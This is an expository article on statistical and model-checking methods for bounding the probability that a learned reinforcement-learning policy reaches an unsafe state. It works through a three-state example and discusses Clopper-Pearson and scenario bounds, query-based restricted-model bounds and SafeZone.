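# Bounding the safety of a learned policy from samples of its actions

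## Policies, Markov decision processes and the probability of an unsafe event

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a thermostat's rule for turning on the heat. When a neural network learns to steer a car or reorder hospital stock, nobody writes its policy down, and it is rarely possible to read the policy from the network's weights. Bounding the safety of a learned policy means finding an upper limit on the probability that it causes an unsafe event, such as a collision or an empty blood bank, after examining only some of its choices. Examining all of them soon becomes impractical as the number of possible situations grows. The methods come from statistics, probabilistic model checking (a branch of computer science that computes the probabilities of events in mathematical models of systems) and reinforcement learning (the training of policies by trial, error and reward).

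These fields share a model of the environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a non-empty set of available actions in each state, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a robot on a grid. The states are the robot's positions. The action "move east" usually takes it one square east, but occasionally its navigation fails and it ends up to the north. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

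The MDP gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a policy chooses the action. A policy is deterministic if it always picks a single action and random if it assigns probabilities to several. It is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state; otherwise its choice may depend on the whole history. Researchers in model checking also call policies schedulers, strategies or adversaries. A run is the sequence of states and actions produced when a policy acts in the environment.

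### From a policy to a Markov chain

Fixing the policy π removes the choice of action and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which consists of states and a probability for each move between them. Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. If π is deterministic and memoryless, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). If π is random, the probability of this move is the average of P(s, a, s′) over the actions a, weighted by the probability that π picks each one.

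A policy with memory can behave differently on different visits to the same state. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, therefore makes every history a state of the chain, which gives infinitely many states. If the policy's memory is finite, a finite chain is enough, because it only has to track the memory's contents and the latest action and state.

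Their running example shows that a policy's memory can change its probability of failure. A system tries to complete a task by either a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise starts over, or a risky one, which succeeds or fails with equal probability. Suppose a policy picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on its first attempt and always picks the safe one after that. It fails with probability 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2. A memoryless policy that picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on *every* attempt can also fail after a restart, so its failure probability x satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.7 · x, which gives x ≈ 0.34.

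### The recursion for the unsafe probability

Mark some states as unsafe. The unsafe probability of a policy is the probability that a run reaches one of them, either within a stated number of steps or ever. For a deterministic memoryless policy, let u(s, k) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps when starting from s. Then:

- u(s, k) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- u(s, 0) = 0 if s is not unsafe;
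- otherwise u(s, k) is the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s, π(s), s′) · u(s′, k − 1).

The risk with k steps to go is the average, over the possible next states, of the risk with k − 1 steps to go. One computes it for k = 0 first, then for each larger k in turn. The risk never decreases as k grows and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. The limit u(s) is the probability of *ever* reaching an unsafe state from s.

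The probability of an unsafe event depends heavily on the horizon. If the risk is one in a thousand at every step, the probability is about 1% over ten steps, 63% over a thousand, and 100% with no limit on the number of steps.

The limit can also be found without iteration, by dropping k from the equation and solving for the values u(s) as unknowns, but the resulting equations may have more than one solution. Parker (2011), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a set of Oxford lectures, gives the smallest example: a harmless state whose only move is back to itself. Its equation is u = u, which every number satisfies, but the true value is 0 because the run never leaves that state. In general, the true values are the smallest solution of the equations. Parker first finds all states from which no path leads to an unsafe state and sets their values to 0. The remaining equations then have exactly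 one solution.

### A three-state example

The following MDP is small enough to work through by hand. Every run starts in s0 and fails if it enters an unsafe state.

| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | moves to s1 with probability 0.9, to s2 with probability 0.1 |
| s0 | b | moves to s2 |
| s1 | c | ends safely |
| s1 | d | fails with probability 0.2, otherwise ends safely |
| s2 | e | fails with probability 0.5, otherwise ends safely |
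| s2 | f | fails with probability 0.1, otherwise ends safely |

Let the learned policy take action a in s0, d in s1 and f in s2. With one step to go, the risk is 0.2 in s1 and 0.1 in s2. With two steps to go, the risk in s0 is 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.19. Every run is over after two steps, so 0.19 is also the probability of ever failing. Nearly all of it, 0.18, comes from action d in s1.

The same calculation works for a neural network when the model is small enough. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied it to a network trained to order platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, while ordering too few leaves patients without. The tool builds the Markov chain from only the states that the trained policy can reach, then passes it to a model checker. The probability of running out within 200 steps was 2.9%. This figure is exact for Gross's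 model of daily demand, but its relevance to a real blood bank depends on how well that model fits. The calculation also required the network's choice in every reachable state, and bounds from samples are for cases where obtaining all of those choices is impractical.

### Three questions about safety

Whether an unsafe probability of 0.19 is acceptable depends on the threshold. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a policy safe if its probability of reaching a bad state is at most a chosen number, which is 0.2 in this example. To check whether this policy is safe, a model checker computes the probability under that policy. To check whether every policy is safe, it computes the maximum over all policies, and to find a safe policy, it computes the minimum. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) list these three quantities in *Easy-to-Use Shielding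 for Reinforcement Learning*.

The policy that plays a, d and f is safe, since 0.19 is below 0.2.

Not every policy is safe, since playing b and then e fails half the time. Checking every policy makes sense when nobody knows who or what will choose the actions. In *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) consider a robot whose choices may come from a component with unknown or even adversarial behaviour, so a guarantee for one policy would be of little use. There are infinitely many policies when randomness and memory are allowed, but some deterministic memoryless policy always attains the maximum probability of an unsafe event, so the example requires comparing only eight.

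Finding a safe policy is a design problem. A safe policy exists whenever the minimum unsafe probability is no higher than the threshold, and here the minimum is 0.01, from playing a, c and f. Whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the policy does elsewhere, so we can't always make a policy safe by banning bad actions one at a time. Among policies that start with a, combining d with f gives an unsafe probability of 0.19 and combining c with e gives 0.05, both under the threshold, but combining d with e gives 0.23, which is over it. Shields, which are components that block or replace an agent's dangerous actions while it runs, have the same problem. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can, in general, both guarantee a probabilistic threshold and leave every safe policy unchanged.

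Bounding the safety of a learned policy concerns one given policy, which training has already produced and somebody is deciding whether to use. Knowing that a safe policy exists doesn't show that training found it. A proof that every policy is safe would settle the matter, but most environments worth worrying about allow some way to cause a disaster, so no such proof is possible there. The maximum and minimum probabilities of an unsafe event are still useful, because the policy could behave in the worst or best possible way in states nobody has examined.

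### What one can observe

How good a bound can be depends on what the person computing it has access to.

In the most favourable case, the MDP is fully known and one can query the policy in any state. Only the policy's behaviour in unqueried states is then unknown. If the policy is deterministic, one query determines its action in a given state. For example, if a query in s1 returns d, the risk there is exactly 0.2, with no need for statistical estimation.

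A simulator lets one observe what happens after an action, but it does not give the underlying probabilities. Simulators differ in where a run can start. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes an idealised kind that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state. A more realistic kind starts every run in the initial state. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it harder to collect samples from regions that runs seldom visit. In the example, only about one run in ten under the learned policy passes through s2, so estimating the risk of f takes roughly ten times as many runs as it would if runs could start in s2. The same paper also distinguishes the kind of access from prior knowledge, because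 someone with a simulator may know which next states are possible but not their probabilities, or may know neither.

A fixed log of past runs is the hardest case, because nobody can go back and try something else. Often a different policy produced the log. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) defines off-policy evaluation as estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy generated. Suppose the log comes from an older controller that always played b in s0. The log then contains many visits to s2 and none to s1, where almost all of the new policy's risk lies. Chi and colleagues describe the two problems as distribution shift (the log reflects another policy's actions) and limited coverage (some states and actions hardly appear at all). More data from the same controller would not help. One can still compute a bound from such a log that is correct with high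 probability, as Kueffner and colleagues note, but the upper and lower bounds may be far apart.

### Confidence, and failures nobody has seen

A bound computed from random samples can be wrong because the sample may be unrepresentative. In an example from Kueffner and colleagues, a coin that comes up heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses very likely has a chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.5, but a coin whose chance is well outside that range could have produced the same tosses. A statistical bound therefore comes with a confidence level, which is one minus the probability, over the random draw of the sample, that the bound is wrong.

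Suppose a tester runs a policy ten times from the start and, if no run fails, declares its unsafe probability to be below 0.1. The policy from the example, whose unsafe probability is 0.19, would pass this test and be wrongly declared safe with probability 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. A policy at exactly 0.1 would pass about 35% of the time. Since the tester doesn't know the policy's unsafe probability in advance, the confidence level must allow for this 35% error rate, so it is only about 65%. The confidence level describes how often the method errs over many repetitions. It is not the probability that a policy which has passed is safe, which also depends on how common safe policies were to begin with.

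Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence that a policy is safe. A million would be much stronger evidence, and could support a very small upper bound on the probability of failure in one more run of the same kind, but not a bound of zero. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. The problem gets worse when the number of steps is unlimited. Kueffner and colleagues ask for the probability that someone who keeps tossing a coin *eventually* gets heads. The answer is 0 if the chance of heads on a single toss is zero, and 1 if that chance is anything above zero, however small. Both answers remain possible after any finite run of tails, so without some further assumption about the coin, the only bounds one can give are a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.

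## Bounds from complete runs

The simplest way to bound a policy's unsafe probability, p, is to run it many times and count the failures. Researchers call this statistical model checking. The tester fixes the number of steps per run, draws every starting state from the same distribution, and records whether each run reaches an unsafe state. If the runs are independent, the number of failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution, so exactly k runs fail with probability C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

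### When no run fails

Suppose all n runs end safely. A policy with unsafe probability p produces this result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows, so a clean record makes large values of p implausible. To turn this into a bound, choose an error probability δ, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence, and find the p at which a clean record has probability exactly δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

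This p is the upper bound, because any policy with a higher unsafe probability produces n clean runs with probability below δ.

At 95% confidence, 300 clean runs give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. Ten clean runs give a bound of 26%. For n clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

### When some runs fail

The 1934 Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Its upper end is the p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the p at which k or more failures would have probability δ/2. For 3 failures in 100 runs at 95% confidence, the interval is about 0.006 to 0.085. If the unsafe probability were 0.085, a tester would see 3 or fewer failures in 100 runs about 2.5% of the time.

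Often only the upper end of the interval matters for safety. The tester can then assign the whole error probability to that side, which lowers the upper bound from 0.085 to 0.076. When k = 0, this one-sided bound equals the zero-failure bound.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval and applies to the average of any independent quantities with a known range. For failure counts, it places the true failure probability p within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed rate, with confidence at least 1 − δ. For 100 runs at 95% confidence, this half-width is 0.136, so 3 failures give an upper end of 0.166, about twice the Clopper-Pearson value. The half-width would be the same if 50 runs had failed. This makes the interval wider than necessary for a fairly safe policy, because the observed rate varies much less from sample to sample when p is near 0 than when it is near one half.

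Even when the true probability is one half, Hoeffding's inequality requires many more runs than Clopper-Pearson. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson.

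Many textbooks teach a third interval, based on the normal distribution, which estimates the spread of the results from the sample. This interval is unsound because if no run fails, the estimated spread is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. A tester could then declare a policy perfectly safe after one run without a failure.

| Method (95%, two-sided) | 3 failures in 100 runs | No failures in 300 runs |
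|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.006 to 0.085 | 0 to 0.012 |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.166 | 0 to 0.078 |
| Normal approximation (unsound) | 0 to 0.063 | 0 to 0 |

Unsound methods are common in practice. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers and found that, for a fixed number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method. Of the ten tools that let the user specify a precision instead, only two used a sound method.

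*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compared Clopper-Pearson with a corrected Wilson score interval. The Wilson interval was narrower when the probability being estimated, p, was near one half, and Clopper-Pearson was narrower when p was near 0 or 1. Budde and colleagues add that the corrected Wilson interval can miss the true value slightly more often than its confidence level allows when p is near 0 or 1. Clopper-Pearson is the natural choice for certifying a policy, because anyone doing so hopes that p is near 0.

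### CORE-RL, an acceptance test for black-box policies

Counting failures doesn't require access to the policy's internals, so it can be used when a vendor supplies a policy only as a remote service that receives observations and returns actions. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) designed an acceptance test for this situation in *CORE-RL*. Its intended users include telecom operators who buy control software from several vendors.

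The experiments used three simulated robots: an ant, a car and a point-shaped robot that has to reach a goal. Four algorithms each trained one policy per robot, which gave twelve policies, and each policy ran 10,000 times per test condition. A run counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or if it exceeded a safety budget. If only the safety budget had counted, a policy could have looked perfectly safe by ending every run immediately. One of the ant policies failed its task in only 1.6% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 80%, so it would have looked good if only task completion had counted.

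A policy passed if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%. Only two of the twelve policies passed without noise. One was an ant policy with a failure rate of 0.81% and a bound of 1.04%, and the other was a point-robot policy with a rate of 2.87% and a bound of 3.28%. The same algorithm, which penalises safety violations during training, produced both. But GS and colleagues trained only one network per algorithm and robot, so the results are weak evidence about the algorithms.

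The same algorithm's car policy failed in 4.60% of runs, which is below the limit, but it did not pass because its upper bound was 5.10%. GS and colleagues wanted their bounds to hold for nine noise settings at once with 90% confidence, so they divided the 10% error probability equally among the nine. If they had tested only the noise-free setting and used the full 10% for it, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. It would also have passed if they had counted only safety violations as failures, since those occurred in 3.0% of runs, with an upper bound of 3.4%.

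A policy close to the limit needs many more runs than one well below it. GS and colleagues calculated the smallest number of runs that certifies a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence, for a single test condition:

| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

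They suggest starting with a small sample and continuing only while certification still looks feasible. This saves runs, but a tester who checks repeatedly and stops at the first pass no longer has the stated confidence, unless the method accounts for the repeated checks.

CORE-RL also uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound each policy's average reward from below, with much less success. The point-robot policy that passed had an average reward of 21.7, but the lower bound was −278. Even with 10,000 runs, the inequality subtracts 1.5% of the reward's possible range from the average. Here it subtracted about 300, so the range must have been about 20,000. The bound is correct but gives almost no information about a policy whose rewards are all in the tens.

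### The scenario approach

Several recent papers on learned policies derive their guarantees from the scenario approach, a theory from optimisation. An engineer has to design something that works under random conditions, such as a bridge under random loads. She samples N conditions (scenarios), picks a design that meets the requirements in all or nearly all of them, and wants to know the probability that the design will fail to meet the requirements in a new scenario. For a policy, each scenario is a complete run.

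The main difficulty is that she has fitted the design to the sample. If she has tuned d parameters and k of the N scenarios still violate the requirements, then with confidence 1 − δ the violation probability is at most ε, provided that

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1. The theorem requires the optimisation problem to be convex, which roughly means that it has no misleading local optima.

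With d = 1, the first factor is 1 and the sum is the probability of k or fewer failures, so the formula is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. With k = 0 as well, it becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the zero-failure bound. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses these two cases to certify a policy that is already trained. For a fixed policy, the scenario approach therefore gives the same bound as counting failures, and some versions of it can give a wider interval. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that an earlier scenario-based interval, used by others for single transition probabilities, is a Clopper-Pearson interval with the error probability unnecessarily divided by the number of samples.

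The theory is useful when someone fits parameters to the runs. With N = 1,000, no scenarios that violate the requirements, and a confidence level of 99.9%, the bound is 0.7% for one parameter and about 2.3% for ten. The nine extra parameters raise the bound as much as observing nine failures would.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) fit a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a region of states from which the policy is likely to stay safe. They collect 1,000 runs of a trained policy and use a neural network to compress each image of the environment into a few numbers. They then fit two linear functions to these numbers, one marking a cautious safe region and the other a generous one. The two fits give a lower and an upper bound on the violation probability, with 99.9% confidence.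 Training then continues from starting states that tend to lead into the gap between the regions, where the policy's safety is in doubt. They presented a short version, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, at the AAMAS conference in May 2026.

For a simulated ant, the bounds were 0.11 and 0.41 before the extra training and 0.09 and 0.18 after it. For CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, they were 0.21 and 0.48 before and 0.10 and 0.15 after. Ordinary training for the same number of additional episodes left the bounds much further apart, at 0.20 and 0.45 for the ant and 0.21 and 0.43 for CartPole.

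The before and after figures are for different policies, so part of the improvement may come from safer behaviour rather than a more precise estimate. The first intervals are also wide for the amount of data. A Clopper-Pearson interval from 1,000 runs at 99.9% confidence is at most about 0.11 wide, however many runs fail, but the ant's first interval is 0.30 wide. The barrier certificate adds a map of where the policy is safe, which a failure count cannot provide.

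Prashant and Easwaran compute their bounds with a shortcut formula instead of the theorem. For one parameter and no violations, the shortcut gives a bound of exactly 0, while the theorem gives 0.7%. Their published intervals may therefore be too narrow.

### Costs and limits

Bounds from complete runs need no model of the environment, only a way to run the policy in it. The formulas don't depend on the number of states, so three hundred clean runs give the same 1% bound for a three-state example as for a car in city traffic, although each run of the car takes far longer. Budde and colleagues note that a simulator can generate runs without storing the state space, so memory isn't a problem.

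Bounding very small failure probabilities takes many more runs. At 95% confidence, a bound of 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. If each run lasts a minute, three million runs take almost six years on one machine. If one run fails, the one-in-a-million bound takes about 4.7 million runs.

Every run also has to end. A fixed step limit ensures this, but the bound then covers only that many steps, so 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps give no evidence about step 1,001. Without a step limit, the tester can count a run as safe only once it can no longer fail. Budde and colleagues explain that detecting this from samples requires extra knowledge, such as a minimum value for the nonzero transition probabilities, and a record of the states visited. Keeping that record gives up the saving in memory.

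The bound holds only for the conditions of the test. The point-robot policy that passed CORE-RL with a failure rate of 2.9% failed in 38.9% of runs once GS and colleagues added random sensor noise scaled to 5% of each measurement's range. Ten thousand runs with clean sensors had not revealed this weakness. Even under the tested conditions, the bound is on the average failure rate, so a policy with an unsafe probability of 1% might fail every time from one starting state in a hundred.

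Randomising the conditions helps only up to a point because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a scenario guarantee applies to the distribution that generated the scenarios and doesn't automatically cover one fixed environment from outside it. A tester who runs a robot's policy in 1,000 randomly varied simulators learns about the next simulator of the same kind, but not whether the real robot resembles those simulators.

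Retraining the policy invalidates the bound as well, but Cloete and colleagues show how to derive a looser one from it. If the new policy is never more than α times as likely as the old one to choose any action, its probability of acting unsafely over T steps is at most αᵀ times the old bound. With α = 1.01, a bound of 1% becomes 2.7% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the factor is about 21,000, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

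The alternative is to test again. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) retrains a robot policy that fails its test, adding the failed scenarios to its training, and then restarts the test from scratch. The guarantee covers only the final policy that passes. Fresh runs avoid testing the policy on scenarios it has trained on, but each attempt gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A tester who expects several attempts should divide the allowed error probability among them.

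Finally, a tester who relies on complete runs doesn't use what they already know about the environment. In the three-state example, someone who knows the MDP needs only three queries to find the learned policy's unsafe probability of 0.19 exactly. Estimating it to within 0.02 at 95% confidence takes about 1,500 complete runs. The policy repeats the same two or three choices, and the tester uses nearly all of the runs to estimate transition probabilities they already knew.

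## Pessimistic and optimistic bounds from sampled actions

In the three-state example, three queries determine the learned policy's unsafe probability, but a tester who only wants to know whether the policy meets a threshold can often stop sooner. After each query, they can calculate the highest and lowest unsafe probabilities consistent with the answers so far, and they can stop if the highest meets the threshold.

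This requires a known MDP and a deterministic, memoryless policy that the tester can query in any state.

### The restricted model

Let Q be the set of states in which the tester has queried the policy π. The restricted model is the original MDP with only the observed action available in each state in Q and all actions available in every other state. The pessimistic bound, U, is the highest unsafe probability of any policy in this model, and the optimistic bound, L, is the lowest.

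Pranger, Chockler and colleagues present this construction in *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) as a way to test policies trained by reinforcement learning. They bound the probability that the policy stays safe, so their pessimistic estimate is the lower one, 1 − U, and their optimistic estimate is 1 − L. Bounding every possible completion of a partly fixed policy is an older idea. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (2021), for example, uses such a bound in a branch-and-bound search for a good policy.

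Both bounds are adapted from the recursion for the unsafe probability. If s is not in Q, the pessimistic bound for k steps, U(s, k), is the sum of P(s, a, s′) · U(s′, k − 1) over the next states s′, where a is the available action that makes this sum largest. The optimistic bound is computed the same way, but with the action that makes the sum smallest.

With no step limit, the bounds are the limits of these values as k grows. The values approach their limits from below, so stopping the calculation early gives numbers that are slightly too low. L is still a valid lower bound in that case, but U may no longer be an upper bound. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) solves this with a method that guesses higher values and then proves that the guess is an upper bound. A guess passes if one more round of the recursion raises none of its values. The "optimistic" in the title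 refers to the guess, not to an optimistic bound.

### Why the bounds hold, tighten and meet

The bounds are sound because the policy π never uses an action that the tester has removed, so it is one of the policies in the restricted model. Its unsafe probability u therefore lies between the lowest unsafe probability in that model, L, and the highest, U, so L ≤ u ≤ U.

These bounds need no confidence level, because the tester estimates nothing. They hold regardless of how the tester chose the states or why they stopped. Unlike someone who counts failures in complete runs, the tester can check the bounds after each query, because every interval contains u.

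The proof requires the policy π to be memoryless and deterministic. A policy with memory might take a different action on its next visit to a sampled state, and the restricted model would then exclude π itself. A random policy causes the same problem, since one query shows only one of its actions.

A new query removes actions from the model and adds none, so every policy that remains was there before. The maximum U over the remaining policies therefore cannot rise, and the minimum L cannot fall.

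The bounds L and U both equal u if Q contains every state that π can reach from the initial state s0. Any policy in the restricted model has to take π's action in s0, which leads to a state that π can also reach, where the policy again has to take π's action, and so on. All the policies in the model therefore produce the same runs with the same probabilities. The tester can skip states that π never reaches and states with only one available action. Pranger and colleagues prove convergence for a model restricted in every state because they want bounds for every possible starting state.

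With no step limit, this interval is also the narrowest anyone could justify from the same answers. Some deterministic memoryless policy attains U and another attains L, and both would have answered every query as π did, so a narrower interval would be wrong for at least one of them. With a step limit, the interval may be wider than necessary, because the recursion lets the action at an unsampled state change from step to step, which a memoryless policy cannot do.

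### The bounds in the three-state example

Before any query, the bounds are the maximum and minimum over all policies, 0.50 and 0.01. Suppose the tester then queries the states in order:

| Answers so far | L | U | Best remaining policy | Worst remaining policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.50 | a, c, f | b, then e |
| a in s0 | 0.01 | 0.23 | a, c, f | a, d, e |
| a in s0, d in s1 | 0.19 | 0.23 | a, d, f | a, d, e |
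| a in s0, d in s1, f in s2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | a, d, f | a, d, f |

The first answer rules out b, so U falls to 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.23. L does not change because the best policy already used a. The second answer raises L to 0.19 but does not change U, since d was already the worst choice in s1. The third answer rules out e, which makes the two bounds equal.

The tester can declare the policy safe once U is at or below the threshold, and unsafe once L is above it. With a threshold of 0.25, the tester can declare the policy safe after one query, because the worst remaining policy fails with probability 0.23. With a threshold of 0.15, the tester can declare it unsafe after two queries, because even the best remaining policy fails with probability 0.19.

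A threshold of 0.2 lies between 0.19 and 0.23, so in this order the tester needs all three queries. If they had started with s2, one query would have been enough, because once they know that the policy takes f there, no choices in s0 and s1 can push the unsafe probability above 0.19.

### Experiments on a grid, a drone and a ski slope

Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a seven-by-seven grid containing lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The agent can face four ways, so there are 196 states, and it must never enter the lava. They trained a neural network policy from one fixed starting position and queried it in the states where the choice of action mattered most. After 33 queries, the bounds showed that the policy was safe from 145 states and unsafe from the other 51. When they queried states at random instead, they needed to query almost all 196.

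A few queries can be enough because a policy has to pass through the states around the lava before it can fall in. If the observed actions in those states lead away from the lava, the policy will avoid it whatever it does in the rest of the grid.

The second test used a model of a drone flying between buildings in wind, with 25,517 states. A policy counted as safe from a given state if its probability of hitting a building or leaving the permitted area was at most 5%. Other researchers had designed the five policies, one for each wind level, to be safe. At the three lowest levels, the policies were safe from every state where safety was possible. At the two highest, Pranger and colleagues found 15 and 775 states from which the policy was unsafe even though a safe alternative existed.

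These results show that the bounds can cover a whole model, but they are weaker evidence that saving queries is worthwhile. In the grid test, querying the network took 0.11 of the total 12.3 seconds. The tester could have queried all 196 states in under a second and calculated every risk exactly, as Gross did for the blood bank. On the drone model, choosing the states carefully cut the total time at the lowest wind level from about 30 minutes to four and a half, but the queries took a fraction of a second either way. Saving queries matters more when each one takes a lot of time or work, for example because the network is very large or somebody has to set up a physical test.

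The tester also has to recompute the bounds over the whole model after each round of queries. For a skiing video game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states into clusters and ran the policy from a fifth of the states in each. If none of these runs failed, they marked the whole cluster as safe. This took up to five times fewer tests, but the method is no longer sound because, as they acknowledge, the policy may behave dangerously in an untested state even if it behaves well in similar ones.

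### A limit on the gap

The gap between the bounds depends on how often the policy enters unsampled states. Let V be the probability that a run under π enters an unsampled state before it fails. Then U − L ≤ V.

To prove this, take any policy in the restricted model. The policy must do exactly what π does until a run enters an unsampled state. Runs that fail without entering an unsampled state therefore have the same total probability, A, under every policy in the model. All other failures come after a visit to an unsampled state. The probability of such a visit is V under every policy, so these failures add between 0 and V. The unsafe probability of each policy therefore lies between A and A + V, and so do U and L.

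With no step limit, the gap also has an exact formula. Let h(s) be the probability that s is the first unsampled state a run enters, and let U(s) and L(s) be the upper and lower bounds for a run that starts in s. The gap is the sum of h(s) · (U(s) − L(s)) over all unsampled states. In the example, the risk ranges from 0 to 0.2 in s1 and from 0.1 to 0.5 in s2. After the query in s0, the gap is 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.22, which matches 0.23 − 0.01. After the query in s1, only s2 is unsampled. V is then 0.1, but the gap is 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04, because the worst action in s2 is not certain to fail and the best one is not certain to succeed.

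V can overstate the gap by much more than this. In the lava grid, the policy passes through many unsampled states from which even the worst remaining policy can't reach the lava. These states count towards V but add nothing to the gap.

V is useful mainly for planning, before the policy is queried, because afterwards a tester can calculate U and L directly. If a tester can find a set of states that 99% of the policy's runs never leave, querying the policy in those states guarantees a gap of at most 0.01, however dangerous the rest of the environment is.

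### SafeZone

In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (NeurIPS 2023), Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz study how to find such sets. They say that a run of H steps escapes a set F if it visits any state outside F. The escape probability of F is the probability that a random run escapes it. V is at most the escape probability of the sampled set, so the gap is too.

A SafeZone is a small set with a low escape probability. The name is slightly misleading because "safe" only means that the policy rarely leaves the set, so a policy that crashes in exactly the same way on every run still has a good SafeZone.

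Ideally, one would find the smallest set, of size k\*, that keeps the escape probability within a limit ρ. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding this set is NP-hard, even for runs of two steps in a fully known Markov chain. No efficient algorithm for the problem exists unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Choosing the states that runs visit most often can fail badly, because a run escapes if it visits even one state outside the chosen set. In a test on a 30-by-30 grid, a greedy method picked 60 states that did not connect with each other, and no test run stayed inside them. Recording many runs and keeping every state they visit can achieve an escape probability of 2ρ, but the set may contain on the order of k\* · H · ln k\* states, because each unusual run can add up to H states that hardly any other run visits.

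Their own algorithm adds runs selectively:

1. Start with a set F that contains only the initial state.
2. Sample a run and count the states in it that are not yet in F. If there are n of them and n is above zero, add them all with probability 1/n, and otherwise discard the run.
3. After each addition, estimate the escape probability of F from fresh runs. Stop when the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε, where ε is the chosen precision, and otherwise return to step 2.

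The final set has an escape probability of at most 2ρ + 2ε, at a confidence level the user chooses. The algorithm allows a smaller error probability for each successive estimate, so repeated checking doesn't lower the confidence level. If the estimates are accurate, the expected size of the set is at most 2k\*. Repeating the procedure about 1/δ times and keeping the smallest result gives a set of at most (2 + δ)k\* states, with overall probability at least 0.99.

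The factor of two in the size comes from the acceptance rule. When a run has n new states, the algorithm adds them with probability 1/n, so each such run adds one state on average. Let F\* be a smallest set whose escape probability, the total probability of runs that leave it, is at most ρ. Until the algorithm stops, runs with new states have a total probability above 2ρ, so more than half of that probability belongs to runs that stay inside F\*. On average, the algorithm therefore adds at least as many states from F\* as from outside it. Since F\* has only k\* states, the expected size of F is at most 2k\*.

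A tester who knows the MDP and queries the policy in each state of F can calculate the escape probability exactly, so ε disappears. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, they can set ρ to 0.005 and expect to need at most twice as many queries as there are states in the smallest set with that escape probability.

This saves queries only if the runs come from a source other than simulation, such as a log that records which states the policy visited but not which actions it took. A tester who simulates the runs has to query the policy at every step, including in runs that the algorithm then discards. They might as well keep all the answers, since extra answers can only tighten the bounds.

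Even a good SafeZone may leave a wide gap. On the same grid, Cohen and colleagues needed 250 of the 900 states to contain a little over 80% of the runs. Querying those 250 states guarantees only that the gap is below about 0.2. The actual gap could be much smaller, but this bound is too loose for most safety requirements. If almost every run enters some state that nobody has sampled, V is close to 1 and the guarantee is useless.

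### Searching for the worst policy

Another line of research samples whole policies instead of one policy's actions. It tests whether *any* policy could exceed a threshold, so it doesn't involve a learned policy.

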